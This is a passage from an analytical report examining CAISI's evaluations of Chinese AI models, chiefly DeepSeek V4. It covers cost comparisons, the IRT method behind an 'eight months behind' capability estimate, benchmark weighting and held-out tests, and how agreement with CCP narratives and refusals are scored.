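| V4 Pro at launch, April 2026 | 1.74 | 0.145 | 3.48 | $0.374 | $0.247 |
| V4 Pro as CAISI priced it, May 1 | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 | $0.257 | $0.119 |
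| V4 Pro after the permanent cut, May | 0.435 | 0.003625 | 0.87 | $0.064 | $0.030 |
| V4 Pro, August version, peak | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 | $0.251 | $0.149 |
| V4 Pro, August version, off-peak | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 | $0.125 | $0.074 |
| GPT-5.4 mini as CAISI priced it, May 1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 | $0.233 | $0.179 |

At launch prices, V4 would have been more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini on this task no matter how much of the input was cached. A month later, it was far cheaper either way. If CAISI had applied the permanent price cut to its own results, keeping token counts and GPT-5.4 mini's prices the same, V4 would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks. It would have been about 65% cheaper on the benchmark where CAISI found it 41% more expensive, and 88% cheaper on the one where CAISI found it 53% cheaper.

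CAISI had a reasonable case for leaving out a discount that was due to end within days, but the omission made DeepSeek look more expensive than it was for anyone buying that week. CAISI could have printed the discounted costs beside the full ones in a few more lines. Under the August prices, the cost ranking at 90% cached also depends on the time of day. DeepSeek's peak hours fall in the Chinese working day, so an office on the American mainland would pay the off-peak price during its working hours.

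Findings on cost date quickly. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the 2025 evaluation left out DeepSeek's V3.2, released the week the report appeared. Three months after the V4 report, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash that cost pennies to use and performed close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding tests, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). CAISI published the token prices behind its 2026 result, so anyone with the token counts can update it.

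### How CAISI chose the American model

To find an American model comparable to V4, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. CAISI's overall capability scores for the two models were close, at 749 for GPT-5.4 mini and 800 for V4.

Filtering models by price before comparing their prices affects the result. Excluding the more expensive American models means V4 can't turn out to be vastly cheaper per token than its rival, which tends to move the result towards parity. For example, the filter removed Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens, according to Hexaware's *The Closing Window* (2026). That is about seven times V4's full price, so V4 would have looked much cheaper if the two models had used similar numbers of tokens.

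The best argument for the filter is that buyers want to compare V4 with its nearest substitute. Someone considering V4 because it is cheap gains little from learning that it costs less than a premium product. The filter also gives DeepSeek a harder test. On most benchmarks, V4 was cheaper than the most competitive American model CAISI could find, which is more convincing evidence of its low cost than being cheaper than Opus 4.6 would have been.

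Opus 4.6 also did better than V4 on several of CAISI's tests, including those for software and cyber, so a price comparison would have been between models of unequal performance. But many companies already pay for a premium model and want to know how much money they would save, and how much quality they would lose, by switching to V4. The filter removes the comparison they need. CAISI could have kept GPT-5.4 mini as the main reference, added Opus 4.6 as a second, and stated the difference in performance beside the price.

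A less obvious problem is that CAISI filtered models by price per token and then measured cost per task. An American model with twice V4's token price that needed only a third of the tokens would cost a third less per task, yet the filter might remove it, which would favour DeepSeek. The filter pushes the comparison towards parity when models use similar numbers of tokens, but its effect is harder to predict when they don't.

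CAISI didn't define "significantly" in its description of the filter, and the result depends on the threshold it chose. At the discounted prices, GPT-5.4 mini's output cost about five times as much as V4's. A strict price limit could then have removed GPT-5.4 mini as well, leaving no American model to compare. If CAISI published its limits and listed the models that failed each part of the filter, readers could see how close the other candidates came.

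### Costs that the price list leaves out

DeepSeek's low prices apply only to its own service. Companies that don't want to send data to China can run V4 themselves or pay another company to host it, but then they can't use DeepSeek's price list to work out what they will pay.

A company that runs V4 itself pays for hardware, electricity and staff instead of tokens. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time, and the research firm Gartner cautions that the model needs particular hardware and possibly custom software to reach its reported efficiency. The cost per task depends heavily on how busy the machines are, because the company pays for them even when they are idle. A company with a few hundred tasks a day therefore pays more per task than one that can spread the expense over a steady stream of millions.

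Outside hosts share hardware among many customers, but they don't all offer the same service. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* explains that a host can lower its cost per token by processing more users' requests together on each chip, which makes every user wait longer. The delay may not matter for a job that runs overnight, but if a programmer is waiting at a screen, it can cost more in wages than it saves in tokens. CAISI's 2025 report also noted slower responses from DeepSeek's models, according to Daily Security Review, but the 35% cost figure doesn't account for time spent waiting.

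Prices may also differ from what the service costs to provide. According to Digital Pakistan, DeepSeek said at launch that V4 Pro cost much more than V4 Flash because high-end computing capacity was scarce, and predicted that the price would fall once new Huawei systems became widely available. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) noted that DeepSeek didn't disclose whether a better supply of Huawei chips was the reason it made its discount permanent. DeepSeek could have been producing tokens more cheaply, accepting a loss to win customers, or both.

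The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help China spread AI through its factories and logistics networks, which strengthens its manufacturing. This possible national motive for low prices makes strategic pricing plausible, but it isn't evidence that the state subsidises DeepSeek's tokens. A subsidy may not matter to a buyer as long as it lasts, but it should matter a great deal to a policymaker who wants to know which country produces AI more efficiently. Neither of CAISI's cost findings shows which country does, because the 2026 calculation uses the developers' selling prices and the 2025 one compares customers' expenses.

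Security failures can easily outweigh differences in token prices. In the invented task with 98% of the input cached, V4 costs about six cents less than GPT-5.4 mini. If each leak of a customer's data by a hijacked agent costs the company $10,000, six more leaks per million tasks with V4 would cancel that saving. A difference that small would be very hard to measure in a laboratory.

A company can't get that number from CAISI's hijacking results, because neither cost comparison included any of the models behind the twelvefold gap of 2025. The tests also measured how often agents followed planted instructions, but a company would need to know how often attackers plant them in the material its own agents read. It could still budget for a screening model, since it can measure that price directly.

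### A finding in DeepSeek's favour

CAISI published the 2026 result under the heading "DeepSeek V4 Costs Less Than Other Models Of Similar Capability", which counts against the charge that it always presents Chinese models in a bad light. CAISI compared V4 with the American rival that was hardest to beat on price and ignored a discount then in force, but V4 was still cheaper on most benchmarks. If CAISI had been determined to publish only bad news about DeepSeek, it could have dropped the cost comparison or put the 41% in the heading.

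The heading is too broad, since CAISI had compared V4 with only one model. NIST's 2025 press release had a similarly broad heading, that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", above a finding about only V3.1 and one American model. CAISI and NIST overstated one result in DeepSeek's favor and one against it, which looks more like a habit of writing broad headings than a preference for one country.

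CAISI did not give the two results equal prominence. The opening summary of the 2025 press release listed cost among the ways DeepSeek lagged, beside Lutnick's claim of American dominance. In 2026, the opening paragraph mentioned only that V4 trailed the frontier by eight months, and the cost result came third among the key findings. CAISI limited its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 to capabilities, security and safeguards, with no cost comparison. There is no evidence that it dropped cost because of the V4 result, but readers of the earlier reports could no longer tell whether the cheapest capable model was Chinese or American.

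## The finding that DeepSeek V4 is eight months behind

CAISI's report of May 1, 2026 opened with an estimate that DeepSeek V4's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek had estimated a gap of three to six months in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). CAISI also found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks.

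American officials read such figures as a measure of their country's lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Security agencies use the figures to judge how much warning they have. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explained that the gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models before anyone can download models with similar abilities but without the same safeguards. For both purposes, it matters a good deal whether the gap is four months or eight.

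### From test scores to months

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table compares V4's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The weights follow from CAISI's rule that all fields count equally, as do all benchmarks within a field.

| Field | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 (points) |
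|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| Software | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
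| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |

CAISI then fitted the one-parameter IRT model, p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty. The computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the successes and failures together. In the standard version, each model's ability ends up at the value where its expected score equals its actual score:

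Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼσ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if model *i* solved task *j* and 0 if it didn't, and wⱼ is the task's weight. The right-hand side always rises with θᵢ, so among models that took the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted score gets the higher ability, whichever tasks it solved. The weighted averages from the table are 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for V4. CAISI's ability scores, which it calls Elo scores after the chess rating system, follow the same order, at 1260, 999 and 800.

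On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

That gap looks much larger than the gaps in nearly every row of the table. On SWE-Bench Verified, the odds implied by 81% and 74% differ by a factor of only 1.5, and on the cyber test by a factor of about 5. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 has a 90% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. With odds 14 times as good, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 99% and 61%. The two models would average 50% and 80%, and the odds implied by those averages differ by a factor of only 4, even though the factor is 14 on every task. Odds 14 times as good therefore don't mean that GPT-5.5 would complete 14 times as much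 work.

To convert ability into time, CAISI needed a history of earlier models, so it used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Older models had taken tests that are now too easy to be informative, a general difficulty with such histories. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. IRT eases this problem by using models that took both old and new tests to place all the models on a common scale. Researchers commonly use it to compare models that took different tests (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*).

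CAISI drew one trend line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI explained that a model counts as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. It started the lines at OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning.

The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart between V4's release date and the earlier date when American models reached the same score. CAISI said both that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, and that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

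If GPT-5 had exactly V4's score, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 58 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4's score, 28 points either way, equals about half a month. But the pace was uneven. On the same assumption, the frontier rose about 200 points in the six months before Opus 4.6 and about 260 in the two to three months after it. A shortfall of 100 points could therefore mean a lag of three months in the first period and one month in the second. The margin of error also covers only the statistical fit, and choosing different benchmarks can change the result much more.

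### What a single ability score hides

The one-parameter model assumes that AI models differ in only one respect. If Opus 4.6 is more capable than V4, it should have better odds of success on every task. Its 199-point lead implies odds about three times as good.

The scores fit this assumption poorly. V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience. Some of these leads may be luck, since in CAISI's July figures they were about three points on FrontierScience and just over one on each mathematics test. But V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The simplest reading is that V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at mathematics and science and clearly worse at hacking exercises, porting programs and abstract puzzles. A score of 800 would therefore understate V4's ability for a company that wants help with calculations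 and overstate it for one that wants a coding agent.

The model also assumes that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply. A common extension gives each task a second parameter, aⱼ, so that p = σ(aⱼ(θ − δⱼ)). A task that strong models often fail for irrelevant reasons, such as an ambiguous question, would get a low aⱼ and have less influence on the result. CAISI chose the version without aⱼ for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance" but didn't publish figures on how well it predicts.

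A single scale suits capability tests better than safety tests, as Desai and colleagues' results suggested. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied IRT to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the variance between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. CAISI's suite measures capability, so it may need fewer factors. CAISI could run a similar analysis on its own data and publish how much a second factor would improve the fit.

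Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly complains that all such estimates hide which capabilities the models have by treating the gap as a single distance. CAISI partly addressed this complaint in July by estimating GLM-5.2's lag on cyber separately.

### How much depends on three tests

Simple arithmetic on the published scores shows how much the selection and weighting of tasks matter. The figures below are averages of percentage-point differences. They don't come from refitting CAISI's model, so they don't convert directly into months.

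| Way of averaging | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 | Opus 4.6's lead over V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five fields weighted equally, as CAISI did | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Nine benchmarks weighted equally | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Four fields weighted equally, without abstract reasoning | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| Six benchmarks weighted equally, without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 4.0 | −0.7 |
| The same six benchmarks, with their three fields weighted equally | 4.8 | 0.6 |

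The three tests removed in the last two rows carry half the weight in CAISI's scheme and account for almost 18 points of GPT-5.5's 20-point lead. Brand and Lambert traced V4's low Elo score to the same three tests. On the other six, V4 and Opus 4.6 are so close that which comes first depends on the averaging method.

Giving each field equal weight is reasonable, since mathematics would otherwise make up a third of the total just because CAISI used three contests. But the rule also makes ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, count three times as much as any mathematics contest and twice as much as the test of repairing real software. An evaluator concerned mainly with national security might give cyber more than a fifth of the weight, and one advising software companies might drop abstract puzzles altogether.

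Removing a model's three worst results will always make it look better, so the four-point gap isn't a better estimate than CAISI's. The remaining tests are also easy for current models. GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of the six, which leaves little room for it to pull ahead. A defender of CAISI can fairly say that hard tests reveal the differences between strong models. This argument is weaker for FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 scored about 80% and still led V4 by only five and seven points.

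Part of V4's cyber score is an estimate. The test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises from a platform developed at Arizona State University. V4 attempted only some of them, so CAISI used IRT to estimate its score for the whole set, filling in the missing results from the pattern of the others. CAISI didn't say how many exercises V4 attempted. In July, it published V4's 32% without a margin of error, although it gave one for each of the other four models.

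Such shortcuts can work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough for several safety benchmarks. Hacking exercises are longer and more varied than safety questions, so this may not hold for them. Even if V4's true cyber score were ten points higher, though, GPT-5.5's weighted lead would only fall from 20 points to 18.

CAISI changed its mix of tests within ten weeks. For GLM-5.2, it fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks instead of 16. The 15 capability benchmarks it described in July cover cyber, software, science and mathematics, but not abstract reasoning, and CAISI didn't explain the omission. The arithmetic above suggests that V4 would also have looked somewhat better without abstract reasoning. The change from an eight-month lag for V4 to a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 therefore doesn't by itself show that China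 gained two months.

### Public and held-out tests

CAISI contrasted its eight-month estimate with the results on benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected and reported. On those, CAISI wrote, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* placed the model ahead of GPT-5.2 on reasoning but marginally behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated from that comparison that it was three to six months behind. On its internal tests of agents, DeepSeek found that V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The two organisations' conclusions were therefore two to five months apart, not the six that CAISI's contrast suggests.

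A developer has a motive to report the benchmarks that favour its model. CAISI wrote that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and hadn't picked benchmarks by their results. This is an advantage over DeepSeek's selection, but outsiders can't confirm the commitment because CAISI's report includes no dated record of it. The commitment also didn't cover which benchmarks appeared in the charts. To illustrate the contrast, CAISI charted DeepSeek's benchmarks beside "benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek V4 lags". By itself, that chart exaggerates the disagreement, though CAISI printed the full table on the same page, where readers could find the tests on which V4 kept up.

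CAISI also relied on held-out tests and named two, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. Such tests guard against both deliberate training on the answers and accidental exposure, which happens when public questions turn up in training text collected from the web.

Separate evidence suggests that the precaution matters. Ihle (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, collected results from eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each one, Ihle set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight one. The gap was eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months falls within the private range. The two results are not fully independent, since both use ARC-AGI-2, but Ihle's private set also includes tests of mathematics,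 machine learning and long software tasks that CAISI didn't use.

The secrecy of held-out tests doesn't explain all of V4's weak results. V4 did just as badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI called public in July, though readers might take it for a third held-out test because CAISI built it. This may be because developers are less familiar with it than with SWE-Bench Verified, which appears in many companies' announcements, or because V4 is weak at hacking. The scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

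"Held-out" is also a matter of degree. CAISI noted that the semi-private ARC tasks "may have been exposed to limited third-parties". Ihle explains that this exposure could favour closed models, because evaluators send them the tasks through the developers' own services but run open-weight models on other companies' machines. Any leak would therefore make the gap look larger. CAISI's procedure has a similar asymmetry, because it ran V4 on rented hardware under its own control and reached American models through cloud services. Nobody has shown that a leak occurred, but CAISI calls both tests "uncontaminated", which is a stronger claim than its own note on ARC-AGI-2 supports.

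Hartford's objection to CAISI's private tests is stronger here than it was in 2025, because PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 together account for half of GPT-5.5's 20-point weighted lead. If PortBench's scoring program rejected some good solutions, only CAISI could find out. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of it.

CAISI's way of scoring ARC-AGI-2 is easier to check. CAISI averaged the scores of individual tasks instead of following the official method, which Brand and Lambert list among their reservations. A reader commenting on Ihle's post gave the official scores as about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, each roughly six points above CAISI's. Since both American scores fell by about the same amount, the change probably had little effect on the gap with DeepSeek V4.

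Brand and Lambert's broader objection is that simple set-ups like the one CAISI used for its agent tests understate what models can do. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program, which lets the model alternate between thinking and using tools until its token budget runs out. Programmers normally use more elaborate software, such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in it. Brand and Lambert give the example of Bun, a large programming project that had recently moved from one programming language to another, with about a million lines changed, at a time when benchmarks implied that such a job was beyond AI.

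Using the same program for every model is one kind of fairness, and tuning the set-up for each model is another. It isn't clear which country would gain from switching to tuned set-ups. Even Brand and Lambert disagree about the size of the gap. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are close to closed ones in true performance, while Lambert thinks closed models lead by more.

### Other estimates of the gap

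UK AISI tested V4 in its July 2026 study of cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 performed comparably to Opus 4.5, a model five months older. AISI also tested it on simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that one, V4 didn't get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of cyber skills even when it came out.

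The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* is at the other extreme. Its charts use Artificial Analysis's combined score, the Intelligence Index, on which V4 matched Sonnet 4.6, released only 2.2 months earlier.

| Source | What the tests covered | V4's nearest match | Lag at V4's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
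| *DeepSeek-V4* | Reasoning benchmarks | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3–6 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated network attacks | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the tasks. UK AISI got two different results for the same model in the same field, depending on whether the tasks were short or long. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussing both V4 and GLM-5.2 in his AI research newsletter (*Import AI 465*), took this as a sign that open-weight models look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. UK AISI was more cautious and treated the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain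 long tasks, and it thought its set-up slightly understated what open-weight models could do.

The rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another can matter as much as the tasks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that, like CAISI's scale, combines many benchmarks through IRT. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the simulated draws representing uncertainty about the scores. Under this generous rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months on the same data. An earlier version of the analysis had put the average at three months.

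Estimates in months also depend on how fast the leading models are improving. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by the software organisation Mozilla, used data from METR, a research group that estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of the tasks closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could. If progress had been twice as fast, the same ratio would have amounted to a lag of only 2.2 months.

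CAISI compared American models with Chinese ones, while UK AISI, Epoch and Mozilla compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. V4 is both Chinese and open-weight, so the two gaps are easy to confuse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how different they can be. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. China therefore led America in open-weight models by about three months.

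Raschka also explains that the measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3, although neither model had changed. CAISI measured V4's lag at its release, but the April version of V4 would have been about 16 months behind by December if its lag were counted the same way as Kimi's 93 days. The eight-month figure is the time between the release of GPT-5 and that of an equivalent Chinese model, and it doesn't predict how long China will take to match GPT-5.5.

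The estimates are closer together for cyber alone. UK AISI's overall figure was four to seven months, and its nearest match for GLM-5.2 on short tasks was Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had also named. In October, Barry reported for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Agreement between organizations that use different tasks is better evidence than a narrow margin of error from any one of them.

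The sources don't even agree on whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert describe CAISI's chart as showing the American lead widening over time. Ihle found that the gap between open and closed models had grown since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, on both public and private benchmarks. Brand and Lambert report that on Epoch's index the gap stayed between three and seven months over the same period. UK AISI found that the gap on cyber had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of roughly seven months for the general gap between the two countries and judges DeepSeek's own figure broadly consistent with them.

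On this evidence, V4 probably trailed the best American models by between three and eight months on most kinds of work, with the longer lags on unfamiliar tests and long tasks. CAISI's figure is at the high end of that range. Its finding would have been easier to use if the headline had given the range across fields as well as the average.

### What CAISI has published about its method

In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of the method "in the near future". The fullest description that followed seems to be a one-page appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment. In it, CAISI defined the frontier, explained where the trend lines begin and described the shaded bands around them, which cover the straight lines that plausibly fit the data. It didn't repeat the rule on weights or show how it computes a lag from the trend lines. Later in July, CAISI used IRT again in its joint test of Kimi K3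 with UK AISI and referred readers to its "prior published reports".

Outsiders could check much more if CAISI released item-level data, which record whether each model solved each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for such releases across the field. Researchers can use these data to see whether individual questions work as intended and whether a benchmark measures one coherent ability or something irrelevant, such as a model's familiarity with the format.

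If CAISI published a grid of results for 35 models, anyone could refit the scale with different weights, drop a benchmark or add a second ability, and then recompute V4's lag in months. CAISI could replace the names of held-out tasks with numbers to avoid exposing their content. Someone outside CAISI would still have to see the PortBench tasks themselves to judge whether they are fair and whether the grader marked them correctly.

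## Counting Chinese government narratives as a fault

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also tested how the models answered questions about Chinese politics. In its press release, NIST reported that the DeepSeek models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP [Chinese Communist Party] narratives" as the American reference models. This finding depends more on the evaluator's judgment than the security findings do. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't send a password to an attacker. To count political answers as faults, an evaluator must first decide which answers are faulty, and people disagree about that.

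### How CAISI counted in 2025

CAISI asked the models 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. Because the questions were free-response, a grader had to decide whether each answer agreed with a narrative on CAISI's list. In its press release, NIST doesn't specify who wrote the questions and the list, how long the list was, who or what graded the answers, what made a narrative "inaccurate and misleading", or whether this test was one of CAISI's private benchmarks. For the method, CAISI refers readers to Section 7 of the full report.

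The criterion matters because "inaccurate" and "misleading" call for different evidence. A grader can check a statement's accuracy against the historical record, but whether an accurate statement misleads depends on what the reader already knows and on the rest of the answer. The statement that Beijing regards Taiwan as a Chinese province is accurate, but it would mislead a reader who asked who governs Taiwan and was told nothing else.

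As with hijacking, the press release gives a ratio without the rates behind it. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was four to six times the American rate in Chinese but only about twice as high in English, where the gap was two or three percentage points. If the percentages refer to 190 answers in each language, the English gap is four to six answers, and a slightly different set of questions could have changed it noticeably.

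NIST's ratio covers DeepSeek's models as a group, and V3.1 may not be typical of them. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored PRC model it had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap, which similarly found that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to then and gave stock answers in the government's own framing.

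The accounts also differ on what CAISI counted. NIST's sentence refers to narratives, while Axios and Ticong refer to responses. One response can contain several narratives, so the two counts can give different ratios.

### Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages

CAISI gave a clearer definition in December 2025, when it published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question from the set. On the most natural reading, if there are *Q* questions, and the answer to question *q* agrees with *a* of the *n* talking points listed for it, then

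score = (1/Q) Σ (a_q / n_q)

A model could score 25% by including one in four of the talking points in every answer, or by including all of them on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest. Users could avoid the talking points in the second case by staying away from certain topics, but not in the first.

In Chinese, Kimi's responses agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528's. In English they agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. CAISI had expanded the questions and the list of narratives since its first report, and warned that the new scores weren't directly comparable with the old ones. Kimi's 26% and V3.1's earlier 12% therefore don't show that Kimi was twice as aligned with the party. The comparison with R1-0528 is sound because CAISI retested that model on the new set.

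Kimi's score rose from 7% in English to 26% in Chinese, an almost fourfold increase that is about the size of the difference NIST had reported between DeepSeek and the American models. An evaluator who tested only in Chinese would have called Kimi one of the most censored models CAISI had seen, while one who tested only in English could have called it "relatively uncensored", as CAISI did for that language. Averaging the two languages gives 16.5%, and averaging all four tested languages gives a little over 8% if Spanish and Arabic count as zero. CAISI avoided the problem by reporting each language separately, which lets an American company with English-speaking customers use the English score and a service for Chinese speakers in America use the Chinese one.

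Other tests have found little difference between languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims spread by pro-China sources and got nearly identical results in English and Mandarin. In a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reported almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The testers used different models and questions, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

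The version tested may matter too. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of other models, but those from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. Filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain CAISI's 2025 result, however, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights.

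CAISI doesn't seem to have kept measuring party narratives in its next reports on Chinese models. The fields it listed for DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 don't include them, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on them. Readers therefore couldn't use these reports to tell whether newer Chinese models were more or less censored.

### Four kinds of answer under one score

One of the ten claims in NewsGuard's test was that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has a mainland Chinese identity card. An evaluator can establish that this is false, and mark a model wrong for repeating it, without taking a position on Taiwan's status.

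Refusals and omissions are harder to score because the model asserts nothing false. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test of models' answers about Taiwan, one Chinese service returned an error message when asked for the date of Taiwan's National Day. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Alibaba's Qwen didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

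Chinese models can look far more censored when measured by refusals than they do in CAISI's figures. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models and repeated the experiment over 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and gave completely inaccurate answers 22% of the time, while GPT-4o refused none, according to Intelligibberish's *The Invisible Censor* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek rejected 85% of 1,156 questions in a test by the security firm Promptfoo. That 85% and CAISI's 5% for V3.1 come from different models and questions, but they also measure different behaviour, since the first counts refusals and the second counts repeated talking points. A model that refused every question would repeat no talking points, so it would score zero on a chart that CAISI labels "higher is more censored", unless CAISI's grader counts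 refusals as agreement.

A refusal may also come from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests for this by comparing how often models comply with benign requests and with requests about 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the China-critical ones. Caution about politics alone would not explain such a large gap. For ten of the 19 models, the gap was under ten percentage points.

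Whether Taiwan is a country is contested. It has its own government, army and elections, but most states, including the United States, have no formal diplomatic relations with it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* nevertheless scores answers on Taiwan's sovereignty as pass or fail. All six Chinese models failed, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 got 0 out of 10 in both languages. A careful answer would set out what is agreed and what is disputed. Stating only Beijing's position is one-sided, which is a real fault, but it differs from fabrication, such as inventing an identity card.

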